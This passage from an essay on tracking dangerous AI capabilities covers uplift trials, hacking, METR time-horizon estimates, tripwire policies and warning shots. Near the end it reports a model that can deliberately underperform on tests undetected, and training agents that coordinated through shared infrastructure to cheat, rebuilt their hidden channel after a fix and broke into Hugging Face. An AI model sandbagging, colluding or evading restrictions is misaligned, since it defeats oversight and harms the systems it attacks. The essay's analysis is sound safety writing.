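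For this reason CSIS wants testers to start with a particular kind of user and the resources that user already has, then determine which of the missing resources a model supplies. A well-equipped laboratory may lack only a design, which a model could provide, but a beginner may also lack materials, equipment and years of practice, which a model's advice doesn't replace.

The 153-person trial used models from mid-2025, which newer ones have long since overtaken. Controlled trials measure real help much better than a quiz does, but they generally take so long that the results describe models people no longer use.

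### What people expected of hacking

Karnofsky's list of dangerous AI abilities that might emerge relatively soon included dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws. Sixteen months later, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws. He was right about the kind of danger, but he gave no date and wrote that predicting when abilities would arrive was "a fraught exercise". A company can use a forecast like that to decide which tests to build, but not to work out how soon it needs them.

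People who extrapolated from past progress would have expected the change later than it came. The UK government first put the doubling time at eight months and later at four, which over a year is the difference between a 2.8-fold and an 8-fold increase. Mythos Preview was also about seven months ahead of the trend in building attacks. A forecast that late is a serious error when defenders have to repair old software across thousands of organizations.

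Tests gave better warning than extrapolation did. A model first completed one of AISI's expert-level tasks about a year before Mythos Preview completed most of them.

Hacking is also easier to test realistically than biology, because a tester can let a model attack a copy of real software without endangering anyone. Test networks are undefended, unlike real ones, but that gap is smaller than the one between writing a laboratory plan and growing a virus.

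### Time horizons and AI research

For AI research, the best-known sign of progress is the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. Researchers at METR time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and have models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works on it. When models succeed, they are usually several times faster than people.

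METR originally found that the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The faster pace gives people much less warning. If a model makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate per hour of work, doubling its time horizon means halving that rate. In the fifty-step project, three halvings raise the chance of success from 0.5% to 53%. Those halvings would take 21 months at the old pace and less than 11 at the new one.

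Forecasters have had trouble keeping up with such changes, and have sometimes misjudged their own errors. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The record was then about five hours. METR soon estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought her prediction was much too conservative. But her original forecast looks better than her correction, because METR reported 27 hours in November. The comparison is rough, since METR had changed its tasks by then.

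The estimate that changed her mind was very uncertain, as she pointed out. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is about thirteen months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months.

The uncertainty grew because few of the tasks were still too hard for the models. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates had taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR tried to fix this by increasing the number of longer tasks from 14 to 31. But it had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated how long the rest would take. Under the new version, the estimated time horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4, though neither model had changed.

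The pace of AI progress is more certain than the level of ability. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in how long the tasks take people. The time horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if all the human times were too high or too low by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, that would shift the date at which models reach any given horizon by more than four months. This is a problem for safety policies, which usually require action when a model reaches a certain level. ErnestScribbler also could not rule out that METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time too.

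### What benchmarks miss inside the companies

Long time horizons on METR's tasks don't carry over fully to research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how its agents perform in the company's own research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. The 46% success rate suggests a time horizon of very roughly two to four hours, about a tenth of the longest in METR's tests.

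Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is far larger if we require success 80% of the time. He compares a benchmark-based estimate of 26.7 hours for early September with a figure of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's own work, which is 133 times smaller. But he extrapolated the 26.7 hours from Epoch's general index. METR's own tests in November gave a maximum of about the same length at 50% success, a much easier standard, so part of his gap probably comes from the extrapolation. Some of the tasks inside OpenAI may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses.

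A benchmark score can exaggerate how close models are to doing a researcher's job, partly because models have weaker judgement than people. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. But it is hard to establish a trend from two verbal grades, and Matt Putz of METR expects this to remain difficult for such tasks.

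Experiments can directly measure how much models help researchers. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast. Measuring this speedup comes closer to what people want to know than measuring a time horizon does, but the pilot covered only one task, whose result is easy to measure.

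The most direct evidence is inside the companies, and the public can't see much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. It also cautioned that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster.

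This estimate surprised professional AI forecasters. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call an acceleration of that size "very unexpected". The most bullish of them had previously given a 50% chance that before 2029 a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers working without AI. All of them now expect this to happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. If METR's estimate is right, the speedup began before they heard about it.

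Tests of real work suggest that benchmark time horizons exaggerate what agents can do alone, while METR's assessment suggests that AI was already speeding up research more than expected. Both can be true, because an agent that fails half of its tasks can still save a researcher a lot of time. People who watch only for agents that can work unaided would miss this speedup.

### Tripwires

Seeing a sign early doesn't help if people then spend months arguing about what to do. Karnofsky therefore wants companies to commit in advance to having certain protections in place if a model has a certain ability, and to delay releasing or developing the model until they do. He calls an ability that triggers such a commitment a tripwire.

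He argues that an ability should qualify only if it could plausibly lead to very large damage and would be difficult to protect against. His rough threshold is a real possibility of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. This leaves out much ordinary fraud, because banks could respond to the first incidents before losses grew that large. His six candidates cover chemical and biological weapons, persuasion, hacking and AI research.

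By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed policies of this kind, and sixteen companies had announced plans to write one. Karnofsky's main complaint was vagueness. A phrase such as "meaningfully improved assistance" leaves a lot of room to argue about whether a model has reached the threshold. He expected this vagueness to matter more as models improved, because they would pass the easy tests without clearly being dangerous.

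That happened in 2026, when Anthropic was unsure about Mythos Preview's capabilities with known weapons, and OpenAI was at first unsure about Astra's hacking capabilities. Anthropic applied safeguards anyway, which is close to Karnofsky's earlier recommendation to assume a strong possibility of danger once a model passes the hardest practical tests. This approach leads to more false alarms but fewer misses, which is a sensible trade when a miss could cost billions.

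Tripwires can also fail to cover a dangerous capability. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release because it was worried about the model's hacking ability, but its policy did not require it to. The decision depended on the company's judgement, which commercial pressure could influence, and another company might decide differently.

A tripwire also depends on models showing what they can do. Astra can deliberately underperform on tests undetected, at least when told to. If a model did this unprompted, a low score would no longer be reassuring, and the scheme of cheap tests followed by expensive ones would fail at the first stage.

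### Accidents as warnings

In AI safety, a "warning shot" is a visible failure that does limited damage but shows that something worse is possible. Early arguments about AI takeover often assumed that there would be no warning shots, because a system clever enough to take over would hide its intentions until it could win.

Uneven abilities make warning shots more likely. A system that is very good at breaking into computers but bad at planning might try something it can't finish, or misjudge its chances, and fail where people could see it. A system equally good at everything would have fewer such weaknesses to give it away. Misuse could also serve as a warning, if a criminal used a model's one strong skill for a serious but limited attack.

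But a visible failure can also falsely reassure people. They may notice mainly that the system failed, or fix the particular fault and assume the problem is solved. Something like this seems to have happened before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to a timeline that CSIS describes, OpenAI accidentally gave models in training some impossible tasks weeks before the break-in. The models used shared infrastructure to coordinate and cheat. OpenAI discovered this when the models' activity caused an outage, then repaired the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training. Within days the agents had rebuilt their communication channel, and they later used it during the break-in.

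The outage was a good warning by most standards. It came weeks before the larger incident, it involved the same behaviour, and the people who could act on it saw it. They treated it as an infrastructure fault rather than evidence about the models. An earlier commitment, for example to stop training whenever agents coordinate to get around restrictions, would have made the outage harder to interpret that way.

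Exaggerating the danger is also risky. If researchers present every odd result as a near-catastrophe, officials and the public may stop listening before a serious one arrives. It helps to ask what kept an accident from being worse. If a human guard or a secure system stopped it, the same protection may work again. If the agent lost track of its plan, the protection is probably temporary, because customers want agents that can follow a plan and developers are already working on that.
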